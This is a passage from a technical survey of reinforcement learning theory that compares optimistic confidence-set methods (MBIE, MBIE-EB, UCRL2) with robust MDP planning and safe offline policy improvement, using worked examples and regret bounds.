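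The L1 set enters the bound through m, which has to grow in proportion to S/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴). For the five-position river with γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the constants in the proof make m about nine billion observations for each action in each position. The theorem therefore establishes that the number of bad steps is polynomial, but it doesn't usefully predict how long learning takes. Strehl and Littman compare their bound with Kakade's, the best lower bound they knew, which is of order SA/(ε(1 − γ)). Without constants and logarithms, the upper bound for the river is 50 billion steps and the lower bound is 1,000.

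The theorem also does not show that MBIE beats R-max, whose bound is better by a logarithmic factor. Strehl and Littman argue that MBIE's advantage appears on easier problems. In an MDP with one state, which is a bandit problem, R-max tries every arm m times, while MBIE stops trying an arm once the upper end of the arm's confidence interval drops too low. When the arms differ clearly in payoff, MBIE provably needs fewer trials.

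### Replacing the set with a bonus

MBIE-EB, for "exploration bonus", drops both sets. It plans with the nominal model and adds a bonus to the value of each action:

Q̃(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) Ṽ(s′) + β/√n(s, a)

The agent can solve these equations with any ordinary MDP planner. Strehl and Littman set β = √(ℓ/2)/(1 − γ), where ℓ = ln(2SAm/δ), and prove the same bound on bad steps as for MBIE.

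The number of states appears in β only inside the logarithm. To keep Q̃ above the true optimal value, the bonus has to cover the error for just one value function, the true optimal one, V*. That function is fixed before the agent collects any data, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to the average of r + γV*(s′). An L1 set covers every value function at once. The largest amount that it can add to an action's value is, by the duality bound,

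γ/(1 − γ) × √([ln(2^S − 2) + ℓ]/(2n))

The bonus is the same expression without the ln(2^S − 2) term and the leading factor of γ. With 100 states, two actions, m = 5,000, δ = 0.05 and γ close to 1, the L1 set can add about 2.2 times as much as the bonus.

But the set adds that much only if the state values span the full range from 0 to 1/(1 − γ). In the river, with γ = 0.9, they span 3.38 out of a possible 10. As the agent's values approach the true ones, the L1 set adds about a third as much as the MBIE-EB bonus, because the bonus is always computed for the largest possible span. This fits Strehl and Littman's guess that MBIE-EB would learn slightly more slowly and need less computation. They left open which is better in practice.

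MBIE-EB's bound on the number of bad steps still grows as S² because only the optimism part of the proof can rely on a single value function. The part about known state-action pairs compares the real and estimated values of whatever policy the agent follows, and Strehl and Littman still require a small L1 error for that comparison.

### RiverSwim and SixArms

In 2008, Strehl and Littman compared MBIE and MBIE-EB with E3 and R-max on two small tasks, RiverSwim and SixArms. The original RiverSwim gives a reward of 5 for swimming left at the near end and 10,000 for reaching the far end. SixArms has seven states. From the starting state, the agent can pull any of six arms, each of which sometimes sends it to a room where it can collect large rewards. Arms that work less often lead to rooms with larger rewards. Strehl and Littman (2004), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Interval Estimation for Markov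 Decision Processes*, had used the same tasks and found that a model-based learner that explored by taking occasional random actions failed to learn quickly on either.

In their 2008 comparison, Strehl and Littman measured each algorithm's total reward over the first 5,000 steps, with γ = 0.95, and reported the best result from a range of settings. On RiverSwim, all four algorithms found the large reward. On SixArms, both versions of MBIE did better than R-max and E3 because they quickly ruled out the poor arms. R-max and E3 settled on a poor policy too early when m was small and wasted many pulls on clearly bad arms when m was large.

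| Algorithm | Best setting on RiverSwim | Best setting on SixArms |
|---|---|---|
| MBIE: reward width 0.3 × largest reward/√n | L1 radius 0 | L1 radius 0.08/√n |
| MBIE-EB | Bonus 0.4 × largest reward/√n | Bonus 0.8 × largest reward/√n |
| R-max | m = 16 | m = 6 |
| E3 | m = 16, threshold 0.01 | m = 4, threshold 0.09 |

These settings limit what the experiments show about L1 sets. On RiverSwim, the best version of MBIE had an L1 radius of zero, so all its optimism came from the reward interval and it was identical to MBIE-EB with a bonus of 0.3. On SixArms, the best radius was 0.08/√n, while Weissman's inequality at 95% confidence gives about 4/√n for seven states, roughly fifty times as much. The bonuses were also far below their theoretical values. With m = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, the proof requires a multiplier of about 54 on RiverSwim, but 0.4 worked best. The experiments are therefore good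 evidence for optimism that fades as 1/√n, but not for sets large enough to carry the guarantee.

### UCRL and average reward

The PAC-MDP criterion compares the agent with an optimal policy that starts from the agent's current state, so an agent that has entered a poor region counts as near-optimal if it does the best it can there. Jaksch and colleagues give the extreme example of a discount factor of 0, where an agent that always takes the largest immediate reward makes no errors by this standard, even if it never reaches the states with high rewards.

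Regret is a stricter measure. If ρ* is the best possible average reward per step, the regret after T steps is Tρ* minus the reward the agent has collected. It includes all the reward the agent lost by being in the wrong state.

Auer and Ortner (2007) proposed UCRL for this setting in *Logarithmic Online Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Reinforcement Learning*. UCRL places a separate Hoeffding interval on each transition probability, so its confidence set is not an L1 set. It follows the best policy for the most favourable model in the set until some interval has halved in width, then plans again.

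Auer and Ortner prove that UCRL's expected regret grows only logarithmically in T, but with a factor of S⁵/Δ², where Δ is the gap in average reward between the best policy and the next best. The S⁵ arises because their proof requires every transition probability to be accurate to within an amount proportional to Δ/S², which takes a number of observations proportional to S⁴ for each action in each of the S states. One factor of S comes from adding up errors over the next states. The Markov chain result they rely on is already stated in L1 distance, so using an L1 set in the same argument would reduce S⁵ to S⁴.

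The theorem also assumes that every policy eventually gets from any state to any other, and it includes the time the slowest policy takes. The river violates this assumption, because a policy that always swims left never reaches position 4.

### UCRL2

In UCRL2, Jaksch and colleagues switched to L1 sets and to a different measure of difficulty, the diameter D, on which the algorithm's bound depends. D is the longest average time needed to get from any state to any other, using the fastest policy for each journey. In the five-position river, the slowest journey is from position 0 to position 4. It takes an agent that always swims right 11.4 steps on average, so the river's diameter is 11.4.

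UCRL2 runs in episodes. At the start of each episode, at step t, it builds an L1 confidence set for each state-action pair with the simplified radius √(14 S log(2At/δ)/N), where N is the number of earlier observations of that pair (or 1 if there are none) and log is the natural logarithm. It also builds a confidence interval for the pair's average reward, with half-width √(7 log(2SAt/δ)/(2N)).

Extended value iteration then finds a policy and a favourable model together. Jaksch and colleagues treat the choice of a model as part of the choice of an action, so in each state the planner picks an action along with any distribution from that action's set. This turns the set of MDPs into one larger MDP, whose best policy is the optimistic one. The planner starts with values of zero and applies the optimistic update without a discount factor, so after i passes each value is the largest total reward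 available in i steps. It stops when the gains in a pass differ by less than 1/√t across states. In the favourable model, the resulting policy earns an average reward within 1/√t of the best that any model in the set allows.

The agent follows this policy until it has taken some action in some state as often during the episode as in all earlier episodes together. The count for that state and action has then doubled, and the episode ends. This rule limits the number of episodes to SA log₂(8T/(SA)), so in the river the agent plans at most 196 times in a million steps. Switching policies frequently would take more computation and also lose reward, since after each switch the agent may first have to travel to the states where the new policy earns its reward.

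### The regret proof

Jaksch and colleagues bound the regret of each episode and add up the results. Random variation in the rewards contributes at most √(⅝ T log(8T/δ)), which is minor. The main argument concerns the episodes in which the confidence set contains the true model.

In such an episode, the optimistic average reward ρ̃ is at least ρ* − 1/√t, because the planner could have chosen the true model. The agent's regret is therefore at most the gap between ρ̃ and the reward its policy earns, plus small 1/√t terms. The rest of the proof doesn't need to refer to the optimal policy, which the agent doesn't know.

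The optimistic estimate can be wrong about rewards or about transitions. The harm from a transition error depends on the span of the planner's values, which is at most D. From any state y, the agent can travel to any other state x in at most D steps on average and then act as it would have from x. It misses at most D rewards on average, each no larger than 1, so the value of x can exceed that of y by at most D. These travel times are those of the true environment, and the planner can use them because the true model is in the confidence set.

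Measured from the midpoint of their range, the values are then at most D/2 in size. Let p̃ be the distribution that the optimistic model uses for an action and p the true one. Let v(s, a) be the number of times the agent takes action a in state s during the episode. The transition error contributes at most

Σ v(s, a) · ‖p̃ − p‖₁ · D/2

This line produces the dominant term of the bound. Both p̃ and p lie within one radius of the estimate, so the L1 distance between them is at most two radii, and the contribution is at most

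D √(14 S log(2AT/δ)) · Σ v(s, a)/√N(s, a)

Each visit therefore adds a term proportional to 1/√N to the regret bound, where N is the count before the episode. An episode at most doubles a count, so N stays within a factor of two of the current count, and the values of 1/√N sum to at most (√2 + 1)√(SAT) over all episodes. The sum is largest when the agent spreads its visits evenly over all SA state-action pairs. Multiplying by D and by the √S in the L1 radius gives D·S·√(AT), up to constants and a logarithm. The other √S comes from having S states to learn about.

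Another term arises because transitions are random, so the agent may have worse luck than the true probabilities imply. These deviations have mean zero, and the proof bounds their sum by D√(5/2 · T log(8T/δ)) plus D per episode. The √T part has no factor of S, so this term matters less when there are many states.

The final result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after any number of steps T > 1 is at most

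34 · D · S · √(AT log(T/δ))

Jaksch and colleagues also prove a bound that, like UCRL's, grows as log T. Its main term is proportional to D²S²A/g, where g is the gap between the best and second-best average rewards.

### How good the bound is

No algorithm can do much better in its dependence on T. For any S and A of at least 10, any D of at least 20 log_A S and any T of at least DSA, Jaksch and colleagues construct an MDP in which every algorithm has an expected regret of at least

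0.015 · √(DSAT)

The construction consists of about S/2 copies of a two-state MDP. In each copy, one state gives reward 0 and the other gives reward 1, and every action moves the agent between them with probability 4/D. The exception is one action in one copy, which is slightly more likely to lead to the rewarding state. Its advantage is so small that an agent needs a large share of its T steps to find the action, but large enough that missing it loses a lot of reward.

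Ignoring constants and the logarithm, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of √(DS). Jaksch and colleagues conjectured that the lower bound has the right powers of D and S, and later algorithms have come closer to it.

The bound's constants are large. Regret cannot exceed T because no reward exceeds 1, so an upper bound above T is uninformative. With D = 10, S = 10, A = 2 and δ = 0.05, the bound falls below T only after about 500 million steps, and for the five-position river only after about 160 million. Careless rounding accounts for only part of this. In the first example, the dominant term alone, before simplification, still takes about 36 million steps to fall below T.

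The lower bound doesn't apply to either example, because both have only two actions. With S = 10, A = 10 and D = 20, both bounds hold. After 10¹¹ steps the upper bound is 3.6 × 10¹⁰, about a third of the largest possible regret, and the lower bound is about 210,000. The upper bound is therefore about 170,000 times the lower bound. The constants 34 and 0.015 contribute a factor of 2,300, √(DS) a factor of 14, and the logarithm a factor of 5.

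UCRL2 uses its conservative radius in the algorithm itself, so the radius can slow learning, which a loose bound alone need not do. In RiverSwim, the radius for a state-action pair stays above 2, the largest possible L1 distance, until the agent has tried that pair about 210 times. Until then the pair's confidence set contains every distribution, so its transition data have no effect on the plan. Getting all ten pairs past this phase takes at least 2,000 steps, while MBIE's whole comparison on RiverSwim lasted 5,000.

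Jaksch and colleagues report no experiments. Auer and Ortner mention that a version of UCRL with intervals based on the observed variance performed about as well as MBIE. UCRL2 has mostly been tested as a baseline for its successors. Filippi, Cappé and Garivier (2010), in *Optimism in Reinforcement Learning and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, found that a variant with confidence sets of a different shape did significantly better on standard benchmarks, with the same regret guarantee as UCRL2. The algorithm in *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) performed poorly at first for only about a tenth as long as UCRL2 did.

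### Beliefs that acting cannot correct

Self-correction requires that acting on a false belief produces evidence against it. Auer and Ortner point out a case where it doesn't. Suppose that no action leads to a certain state, but the agent doesn't know this. UCRL2 assumes that the state gives the maximum reward of 1 and that every action has a small chance of leading there. More data make that chance smaller but never zero, and receiving a reward of 1 forever would justify a very long wait. Jaksch and colleagues confirm that UCRL2 can therefore fail to find the optimal policy. They suggest giving zero probability to transitions the agent has never seen and doing some extra exploration between episodes, which would add a large constant to the bound.

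An optimistic agent can also make an error it can't undo, because it finds out whether an action is harmful by taking it. If the action leads to a region with no way out, the agent learns this too late to avoid it. UCRL2's regret bound assumes a finite diameter, which rules out such regions, and the bound is vacuous without that assumption. MBIE's guarantee still holds in such an environment, but only because it compares the agent's performance with the best achievable from its current state, even if the agent is already trapped.

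Both proofs also require the set to contain the true model. Without this, UCRL2's proof can no longer guarantee that ρ̃ ≥ ρ* − 1/√t. The most favourable model in the set may predict less reward than the optimal policy would actually collect, so the gap between predicted and collected reward no longer bounds the regret. Two later steps also fail, because the distance between p̃ and p may exceed two radii and the span of the planner's values may exceed D. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* explicitly states that the bound on the span requires the true model to be in the set.

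When sampling error is the only error, the confidence set's failures to include the true model hardly matter. The set at step t excludes the true model with probability below δ/(15t⁶), and Jaksch and colleagues show that, with high probability, the episodes affected add at most √T to the regret. Under misspecification, the set may exclude the true model in every episode after a certain point, leaving only the trivial regret bound, T. The optimistic planner can then stop swimming permanently, as the nominal planner did, if swimming looks worse than staying even under the best model in the set.

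## The case for robust planning over the same set

Optimistic planning relies on later experience to correct its overestimates, but often a planner must commit to a policy before gathering more data. A hospital or a farm may have to choose a policy using only a log of past decisions, because experiments would take too long or cost too much. Petrik and Russell (2019) study this setting, called batch or offline reinforcement learning, in *Beyond Confidence Regions*. If the log makes a bad policy look good, the hospital or farm finds out only after deploying it.

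Picking the policy with the highest estimate makes such mistakes likely. Suppose one action has a true success rate of 0.8 and has succeeded in 800 of 1,000 trials. Fifty other actions have a true success rate of 0.3 and only two trials each. The chance that at least one of the fifty succeeded both times is about 99%. A planner that relies on the estimates alone will then choose an action with an estimated success rate of 1 and a true rate of 0.3. An optimistic agent could make the same choice, but it would go on to learn the true rate. A robust planner uses the lowest success rate that each L1 set allows. With 95% confidence over all 51 sets, this is 0.74 for the well-tried action and 0 for the others, so it chooses the well-tried action.

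The robust planner also computes a value that its policy will reach or exceed with high probability. Petrik and Russel call this a safe return estimate. A low estimate is useful because people may then decide to collect more data or keep the policy they already have.

### A game against nature

A robust MDP replaces the single transition model with an ambiguity set, the set of models the planner protects against. The term comes from decision analysis. Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* (2002) uses "uncertainty" for random events with known probabilities and "ambiguity" for unknown probabilities. This technical report, which became a journal article in 2005, is one of the founding works on robust MDPs. Another is Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003), motivated by the observation that the best policy can be very sensitive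 to errors in the transition probabilities.

The theory treats planning as a game. The planner chooses a policy, and an imaginary opponent called nature sees it and chooses the model in the set that gives that policy the lowest value. The planner therefore looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) builds this set of models, called the ambiguity set, as a confidence region from past observations.

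For rectangular sets, the solution satisfies the robust Bellman equation, which describes the table of values that the robust update leaves unchanged:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ **min** Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

Replacing min with max turns this into the optimistic planner's equation. Iyengar notes that every result about robust values has a counterpart for optimistic values.

The robust equation is correct because rectangularity lets the planner work backwards. At the last step, the worst distribution for each state and action is the one with the lowest expected final value. One step earlier, the problem is the same, with the values just computed in place of the final ones. The distribution chosen at one step doesn't restrict the choices at later steps, so the worst model for the whole sequence combines the worst distributions from each step. Iyengar proves that the planner then needs no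 randomness and no memory of earlier states.

The game lets nature choose different distributions on different visits to the same state, although the real environment has only one. This doesn't change the worst-case value of a stationary policy, because nature faces the same problem on every visit and can do no better than to choose the same distribution each time.

### What independent worst cases cost

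Rectangularity can make the planner much too cautious. Suppose a boat must complete a journey of two legs, and the wind is either east or west throughout. An east wind gives success probabilities of 0.9 on the first leg and 0.5 on the second, and a west wind gives 0.5 and 0.9. The chance of completing both legs is 0.45 in either wind. A rectangular set that includes both winds also includes a west wind on the first leg and an east wind on the second, so the robust planner computes a chance of 0.25.

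Keeping the two legs linked gives the right answer but makes planning harder. The outcome of the first leg now carries information about the second, so the best policy may depend on what has already happened. Ho and colleagues point out that this can occur with general ambiguity sets, and that the best policy may also involve randomness. Even finding the best policy that ignores history is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time.

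The sets discussed so far are (s,a)-rectangular, meaning that nature chooses separately for each state and action, as if it saw the agent's action first. An s-rectangular set is a compromise in which nature still chooses separately for each state, but must fix the distributions for all the actions there before it sees which one the agent takes. Ho and colleagues give each state a single L1 budget, shared across the errors of all its actions.

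Suppose a state has two actions, each with an estimated success probability of 0.5. If each action has its own L1 radius of 0.4, nature can lower both probabilities to 0.3. In an s-rectangular set, the two actions can instead share a budget of 0.4. If the agent always takes the same action, nature can spend the whole budget on it and still lower its success probability to 0.3. If the agent picks an action by tossing a fair coin, nature can lower one action's probability by 0.2, but the agent takes that action only half the time, so the overall success probability falls only to 0.4. This is why the best policies for s-rectangular sets are often randomized.

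A shared budget makes sense for sampling error, since large errors seldom occur everywhere at once. In the river, suppose the set for each middle position has a 5% chance of missing the true distribution, independently of the others. The chance that all three errors reach their radii is then at most 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. The robust value assumes that all three do, in the harmful direction. But errors with a common cause occur together, as when a strong current makes swimming harder at every position.

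### Why the robust value is a lower bound

Petrik and Russell's Theorem 3.2 shows that if the L1 sets all contain the true distributions with probability at least 1 − δ, then with at least that probability the robust value of every policy is no higher than its true value from every state.

To prove it, take any policy and let V̂ be its robust value and V its true value. Suppose the sets contain the true distributions, and let p* be the true distribution for the action that the policy takes in state s. The minimum over a set can't exceed the expected value under one of its members, so

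V̂(s) ≤ R(s, a) + γ Σ p*(s′) V̂(s′)

The true value satisfies the same relation with equality:

V(s) = R(s, a) + γ Σ p*(s′) V(s′)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

V̂(s) − V(s) ≤ γ Σ p*(s′) [V̂(s′) − V(s′)]

Let D be the largest value of V̂ − V over all states. The right-hand side is γ times an average of these differences, so it is at most γD. This bound holds for every state, including the one where the difference is D, so D ≤ γD. Since γ is below 1, D can't be positive, so V̂ never exceeds V.

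Petrik and Russell get the stated probability by splitting δ equally among the SA sets.

The bound holds for all policies at once, which matters because the planner picks its policy using the same data that determine the sets.

When the sets contain the true model, this gives the lower half of the bracket that Taleghan and colleagues use in their stopping rule:

robust value of the chosen policy ≤ its true value ≤ optimal value ≤ optimistic value

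In the earlier river example, with a radius of 0.20 around the mistaken estimate, the four values from position 0 are 1, 1, 1.77 and 1.98. The robust planner stays at position 0 and correctly reports a value of 1, but the guarantee does not cover the 0.77 that the planner gives up by not swimming.

More data would change the robust planner's recommendation. Suppose the estimates match the true probabilities, the two ends of the river are known exactly, and the agent has tried each middle position equally often. The planner then starts to recommend swimming when the radius falls to about 0.155, which takes about 400 strokes at each middle position at 95% confidence for each set.

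Petrik and Russell's experiments suggest that this is more caution than the guarantee requires. A 95% guarantee allows the robust value to exceed the true value in about 5% of data sets, but it never did in 100 simulated data sets from RiverSwim. It also never did with L1 sets in a test with a single action and five next states. Taking the worst case independently in each state can't explain that second result, so the L1 sets themselves must be larger than necessary. Petrik and Russell therefore propose sets fitted to particular value functions.

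### Fast robust updates

The sorting procedure is enough for plain L1 sets. Nilim and El Ghaoui showed that updates over sets based on Kullback–Leibler divergence have the same worst-case complexity as ordinary updates. Ho and colleagues provide fast updates for weighted L1 distances and for s-rectangular sets.

One method for (s,a)-rectangular sets starts at a radius of zero, where the worst model is the nominal one, and tracks how the worst model changes as the radius grows. At each point, probability moves from just one state to one other. If the L1 norm weights all states equally, the state that gains probability is always the least valuable one. With unequal weights, moving probability to a more valuable state can lower the expected value more for the same increase in radius.

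In one example, four states have values 2.9, 0.9, 1.5 and 0, and weights 1, 1, 2 and 2. Moving one unit of probability from the first state to the last lowers the value by 2.9 and uses 1 + 2 = 3 units of radius, a rate of 0.97 per unit of radius. Moving it from the first state to the second lowers the value by 2.0 but uses 2 units, a rate of 1.00. To find the worst model, the method therefore moves probability to the second state first. It sorts all such pairs of states by rate and works down the list.

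For s-rectangular sets, the planner has to find how nature would divide its budget among the actions. Ho and colleagues guess a value u and calculate how much L1 budget nature needs to bring every action down to u. If the total is within the budget, u is too high or exactly right; otherwise it is too low. They repeatedly halve the range for u to find the answer. In the coin-toss example, bringing both actions down to 0.4 takes 0.2 for each, which uses the whole budget of 0.4.

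With equal weights, an s-rectangular update for one state takes time proportional to SA log(SA), compared with a worst case of (SA)^4.5 for general linear programming. Ho and colleagues timed their methods against Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, on 200 updates of every state in two problems: controlling a retailer's inventory and balancing a pole on a moving cart.

| Problem | Type of set | Gurobi | Ho and colleagues |
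|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory, 500 states | (s,a), equal weights | 583 s | 0.36 s |
| Inventory, 500 states | (s,a), unequal weights | 440 s | 20.7 s |
| Inventory, 500 states | s, equal weights | 1,716 s | 19.7 s |
| Cart and pole, 4,000 states | (s,a), equal weights | 23.4 s | 1.9 s |

The speed-up over Gurobi ranges from about 12 to 1,600 times. It is largest for plain L1 sets with many actions, but this overstates the practical gain because sorting methods already existed for these sets. The gains for s-rectangular sets are more important, since Ho and colleagues knew of no earlier specialised method for them.

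Partial policy iteration also reduces the number of slow updates. It alternates between improving the policy and estimating the current policy's robust value. The estimate can be rough at first but must become more accurate each round, because errors that don't shrink fast enough could prevent convergence. On the inventory problem with 1,000 states and unequal weights, partial policy iteration took 6.9 seconds for (s,a)-rectangular sets, compared with 394 seconds for repeated robust updates alone. On the cart-and-pole problem with equal weights, it was at most about 2.5 times as fast as repeated robust updates for (s,a)-rectangular sets and about 8 times as fast for s-rectangular sets.

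In these tests, Ho and colleagues restricted nature to next states with positive probability in the nominal model. They warn that the policies can become too conservative without this restriction.

### Improving on a policy already in use

An organisation with a log usually has the policy that produced it, called the baseline. The organisation may care less about a guaranteed value than about whether a new policy would do worse than the baseline. A simple test is to adopt the new policy only if its worst-case value exceeds the baseline's best-case value. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) shows that this test can reject the best policy.

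Their example has two states, and the effects of actions are known only in the first. There, the baseline's action is worse than the optimal policy's by 1. In the second state, both policies take the same action, which returns 10 under one model and −10 under another. The optimal policy is therefore worth 11 or −9 and the baseline 10 or −10, so the optimal policy is better by 1 under either model. The test still rejects the optimal policy because it compares that policy's worst return, −9, with the baseline's best, 10. The test would also reject the baseline compared with itself, because −10 is less than 10.

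Petrik and colleagues instead compare the two policies under the same model. They look for the policy π that maximizes

min over models P in the set of [ value of π under P − value of the baseline under P ]

The baseline scores 0, so the best policy scores at least 0. If the set contains the true model, the chosen policy is at least as good as the baseline. In the example, the optimal policy scores 1.

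The best policy may have to be randomized. If one change to the baseline gains 1 under the first model and nothing under the second, and another change does the reverse, neither change alone guarantees a gain. Choosing between them by coin toss guarantees an expected gain of 0.5 under either model.

This problem is NP-hard even with (s,a)-rectangular L1 sets. A model that harms the new policy at some state may harm the baseline there too, so one policy's values aren't enough to determine the worst distribution for each state. Petrik and colleagues therefore propose an approximation that assumes no error in the transitions for the baseline's own actions. The baseline then has the same value under every model, and the problem becomes an ordinary robust MDP. The guarantee depends on this assumption, which is reasonable if the baseline produced the log, since its own actions will have the most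 data.

They tested the approximation on a model of customers using a website and on buying and selling electricity with a battery. On the website problem, planning with the nominal model could do much worse than the baseline when data were scarce, whereas the approximation reliably improved on it. The battery problem has about 1,000 state-action pairs, but the physics of charging is well understood and only the movement between ten price levels is uncertain. Restricting the ambiguity set to the price movements greatly reduced the data needed.

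Petrik and colleagues also bound how far the exact solution can fall short of the optimal policy. The loss never exceeds the baseline's own loss, and it is at most

2γRmax/(1 − γ)² × (average L1 error along the optimal policy + average L1 error along the baseline)

Here "error" means the radius of the set, and each average weights states by the discounted time the policy spends in them. Data are therefore needed only in the states these two policies visit. The corresponding bound for nominal planning uses the largest error anywhere in the table.

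The condition is still hard to meet. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the multiplier is 180 and no two values can differ by more than 20, so the bound is informative only if the two averages add up to less than about 0.11. With 100 states and two actions, it takes about 62,000 observations of a state-action pair to reduce its radius to 0.05. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes the data requirements of such guarantees as substantial.

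A more practical method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), uses a count instead of an ambiguity set. It changes the baseline only for state-action pairs that appear in the log at least a threshold number of times. Suppose the baseline takes three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the third falls below the threshold. SPIBB keeps the third at 0.1 and gives the remaining 0.9 to whichever of the other two has the higher estimated value. *Deep SPI* (2025) presents SPIBB as a way to avoid satisfying a constraint for every model in a set.

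SPIBB therefore needs enough data on each pair where it might depart from the baseline. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) describes a binary search that computes the threshold from the chosen confidence level and the largest acceptable loss. As its title indicates, the paper aims to reduce the amount of data needed by using known structure in the environment, as the battery example did.

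Another approach tests the finished policy on separate data. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) uses one part of the data to choose a candidate policy for a yes-or-no decision and the rest to compute a lower confidence bound on its gain over the baseline. It adopts the candidate only if this bound is above zero. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, it returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time. Because the test data are not used to choose the candidate, the bound has to hold for only one policy. However, splitting the data leaves less for finding a good candidate.

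### Subtracting a penalty

Offline learners can also replace the ambiguity set with a penalty, just as MBIE-EB replaces the optimistic set with a bonus. They plan with the nominal model and subtract an amount that shrinks as the count n(s, a) grows:

Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − β/√n(s, a)

If the penalty is large enough to cover the estimation error, the result is a lower confidence bound on the policy's value.

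Like such methods, robust planning can find a good policy without good data on every action. Suppose the planner chooses the policy with the highest lower bound on value. That policy's true value is at least its lower bound, which is at least the optimal policy's lower bound. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the optimal policy's true value and its lower bound. For the penalty method, this gap is at most twice the optimal policy's expected total discounted penalty.

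The log therefore needs to cover the state-action pairs that the optimal policy uses, a condition called single-policy coverage. Poor data on other actions does no harm, because the penalty keeps the planner away from them. In the example with 51 actions, the fifty poorly sampled ones didn't mislead the robust planner. But if the best action had been among those fifty, neither method would have found it.

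The penalty is harder to choose than MBIE-EB's bonus because it has to cover the error for the values that the planner computes from the log, whereas the bonus only has to cover the error for the true optimal value function. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) proves a bound of this kind for a transformed version of the planner's values. The leading term is proportional to √(V/n), where V is the estimated variance of the next state's value. The bound depends only logarithmically on the number of states S, whereas an L1 radius grows roughly as √S.

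The same paper deals with average reward, where the log must also cover transient states, which a policy may pass through once on the way to the region where it earns its reward. These states have no weight in the policy's long-run average, but the agent still has to know how to get through them.

### A robust learner that stops learning

Robust planning is designed for a single decision from fixed data. An agent that repeatedly acts and replans this way can keep choosing a poor action forever.

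Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions in the same state. Each action leads to either a success state, with reward 1, or a failure state, with reward 0, and then back to the original state. The agent knows that the familiar action succeeds with probability 0.5. The new action's success probability is 0.8, but the agent has to estimate it. It has tried the new action ten times and succeeded eight times, so its estimate is exactly right.

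With two outcomes and ten trials, the 95% L1 radius is about 0.86. The worst-case model in the set therefore moves a probability of 0.43 from success to failure, which lowers the success probability in the robust Bellman equation to 0.37. The familiar action guarantees 0.5, so the agent chooses it. This produces no data about the new action, so the agent will compare the same two values the next time it plans. An optimistic agent would value the new action as if it always succeeded, and would try it again.

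Eleven more trials with about the same success rate would raise the robust figure above 0.5, but the robust agent never makes them. It loses an average of 0.3 per choice. Since a choice and its outcome take two steps, the loss adds up to 150,000 after a million steps.

The guarantee still holds, since the agent collects the promised 0.5 per choice. Adjusting the sets to remain valid at every step, as UCRL2 does, makes the radius grow slowly with time for any action whose count stays the same. This growth eventually leads an optimistic agent to retry a neglected action, but it makes a robust agent value that action even less.

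## The case against L1 sets

An L1 set limits the error in the expected next value for every value function at once. A planner uses only a few of those functions, so the set needs more data than the planner's calculations do. This objection applies to both optimistic and robust planning.

Suppose an action has 100 possible next states, and the agent wants the expected next value to be accurate to within 0.1 of the span, with 95% confidence. An L1 set guarantees this at a radius of 0.2, which takes about 3,600 observations. For a value function fixed before the agent collects any data, Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to the average of the observed next values, and about 185 observations are enough. With 1,000 possible next states, the L1 set needs about 34,800 observations, while Hoeffding's inequality still needs 185.

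The transition estimates are still poor after 185 observations. If all 100 next states are equally likely, the L1 error averages about 0.58, so there is a value function whose expected value is off by about 0.29 of its span. But a function chosen without looking at the data is very unlikely to match the errors closely enough to be that far off.

### Why the value function isn't fixed in advance

The agent uses the same counts to estimate transitions and to compute its value function. In the river, the value of position 3 depends on the estimated results of swimming from position 2, because the current sometimes carries the agent back there. If the agent has had bad luck at position 2, it will underestimate both its chance of moving forward from there and the value of position 3. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017) point out in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* that this dependence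 rules out a straightforward use of Hoeffding's inequality. Jaksch and colleagues avoid the problem by covering every value function, which introduces a factor of √S.

Another option is to cover a smaller class of functions. Petrik and Russell consider value functions that rise steadily from one state to the next, as the values of swimming right do in the river. For such a function, only the events of landing at or beyond a given state matter. There are about S of these, compared with 2^S sets of states, and replacing 2^S with S in the radius cuts the 3,600 observations to about 380. The ordering of states by value is known in few problems, and Petrik and Russell use this smaller set mainly to test how conservative the general one is.

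A proof can also treat the true optimal value function V* separately, since V* doesn't depend on the data. The proof for MBIE-EB does this in half of its argument, and the proof for UCBVI, the algorithm of Azar and colleagues, does it throughout. Finally, a Bayesian analysis treats the data as given and the true model as random. The computed value function is then fixed, and Petrik and Russell use this to justify smaller sets for robust planning.

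### Every optimistic set amounts to a bonus

To compare L1 sets with the alternatives, it helps to put them all in the same form. The optimistic update looks for the distribution p in the set with the highest expected next value, and that value splits into two parts:

max Σ p V = Σ P̂ V + max Σ (p − P̂) V

The first part is the ordinary expected value under the nominal model. The second is an exploration bonus, so an agent that plans for the best model in a set acts exactly like one that plans with the nominal model and adds this bonus. Neu and Pike-Burke (2020), in *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, call the bonus the conjugate of the distance that defines the set. For a distance D and a radius ε, it is

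D*(V | ε, P̂) = max { Σ (p − P̂) V : D(p, P̂) ≤ ε }

The split is easy to see in a single update. Neu and Pike-Burke prove that it also holds for the whole problem of choosing a policy and a model together, in tasks made up of episodes of H steps. They describe a policy by how often it visits each state and action. The problem multiplies these frequencies by the unknown transition probabilities, so it isn't convex and the usual duality theorems don't apply. They replace each product with one variable, the frequency of a complete transition from a state and action to a next state. The problem then becomes convex if the distance is convex and scales in proportion when both of its arguments do, and its dual is ordinary planning with the bonus. All norms meet these conditions, as do all f-divergences, including Kullback–Leibler (KL) and chi-squared divergence.

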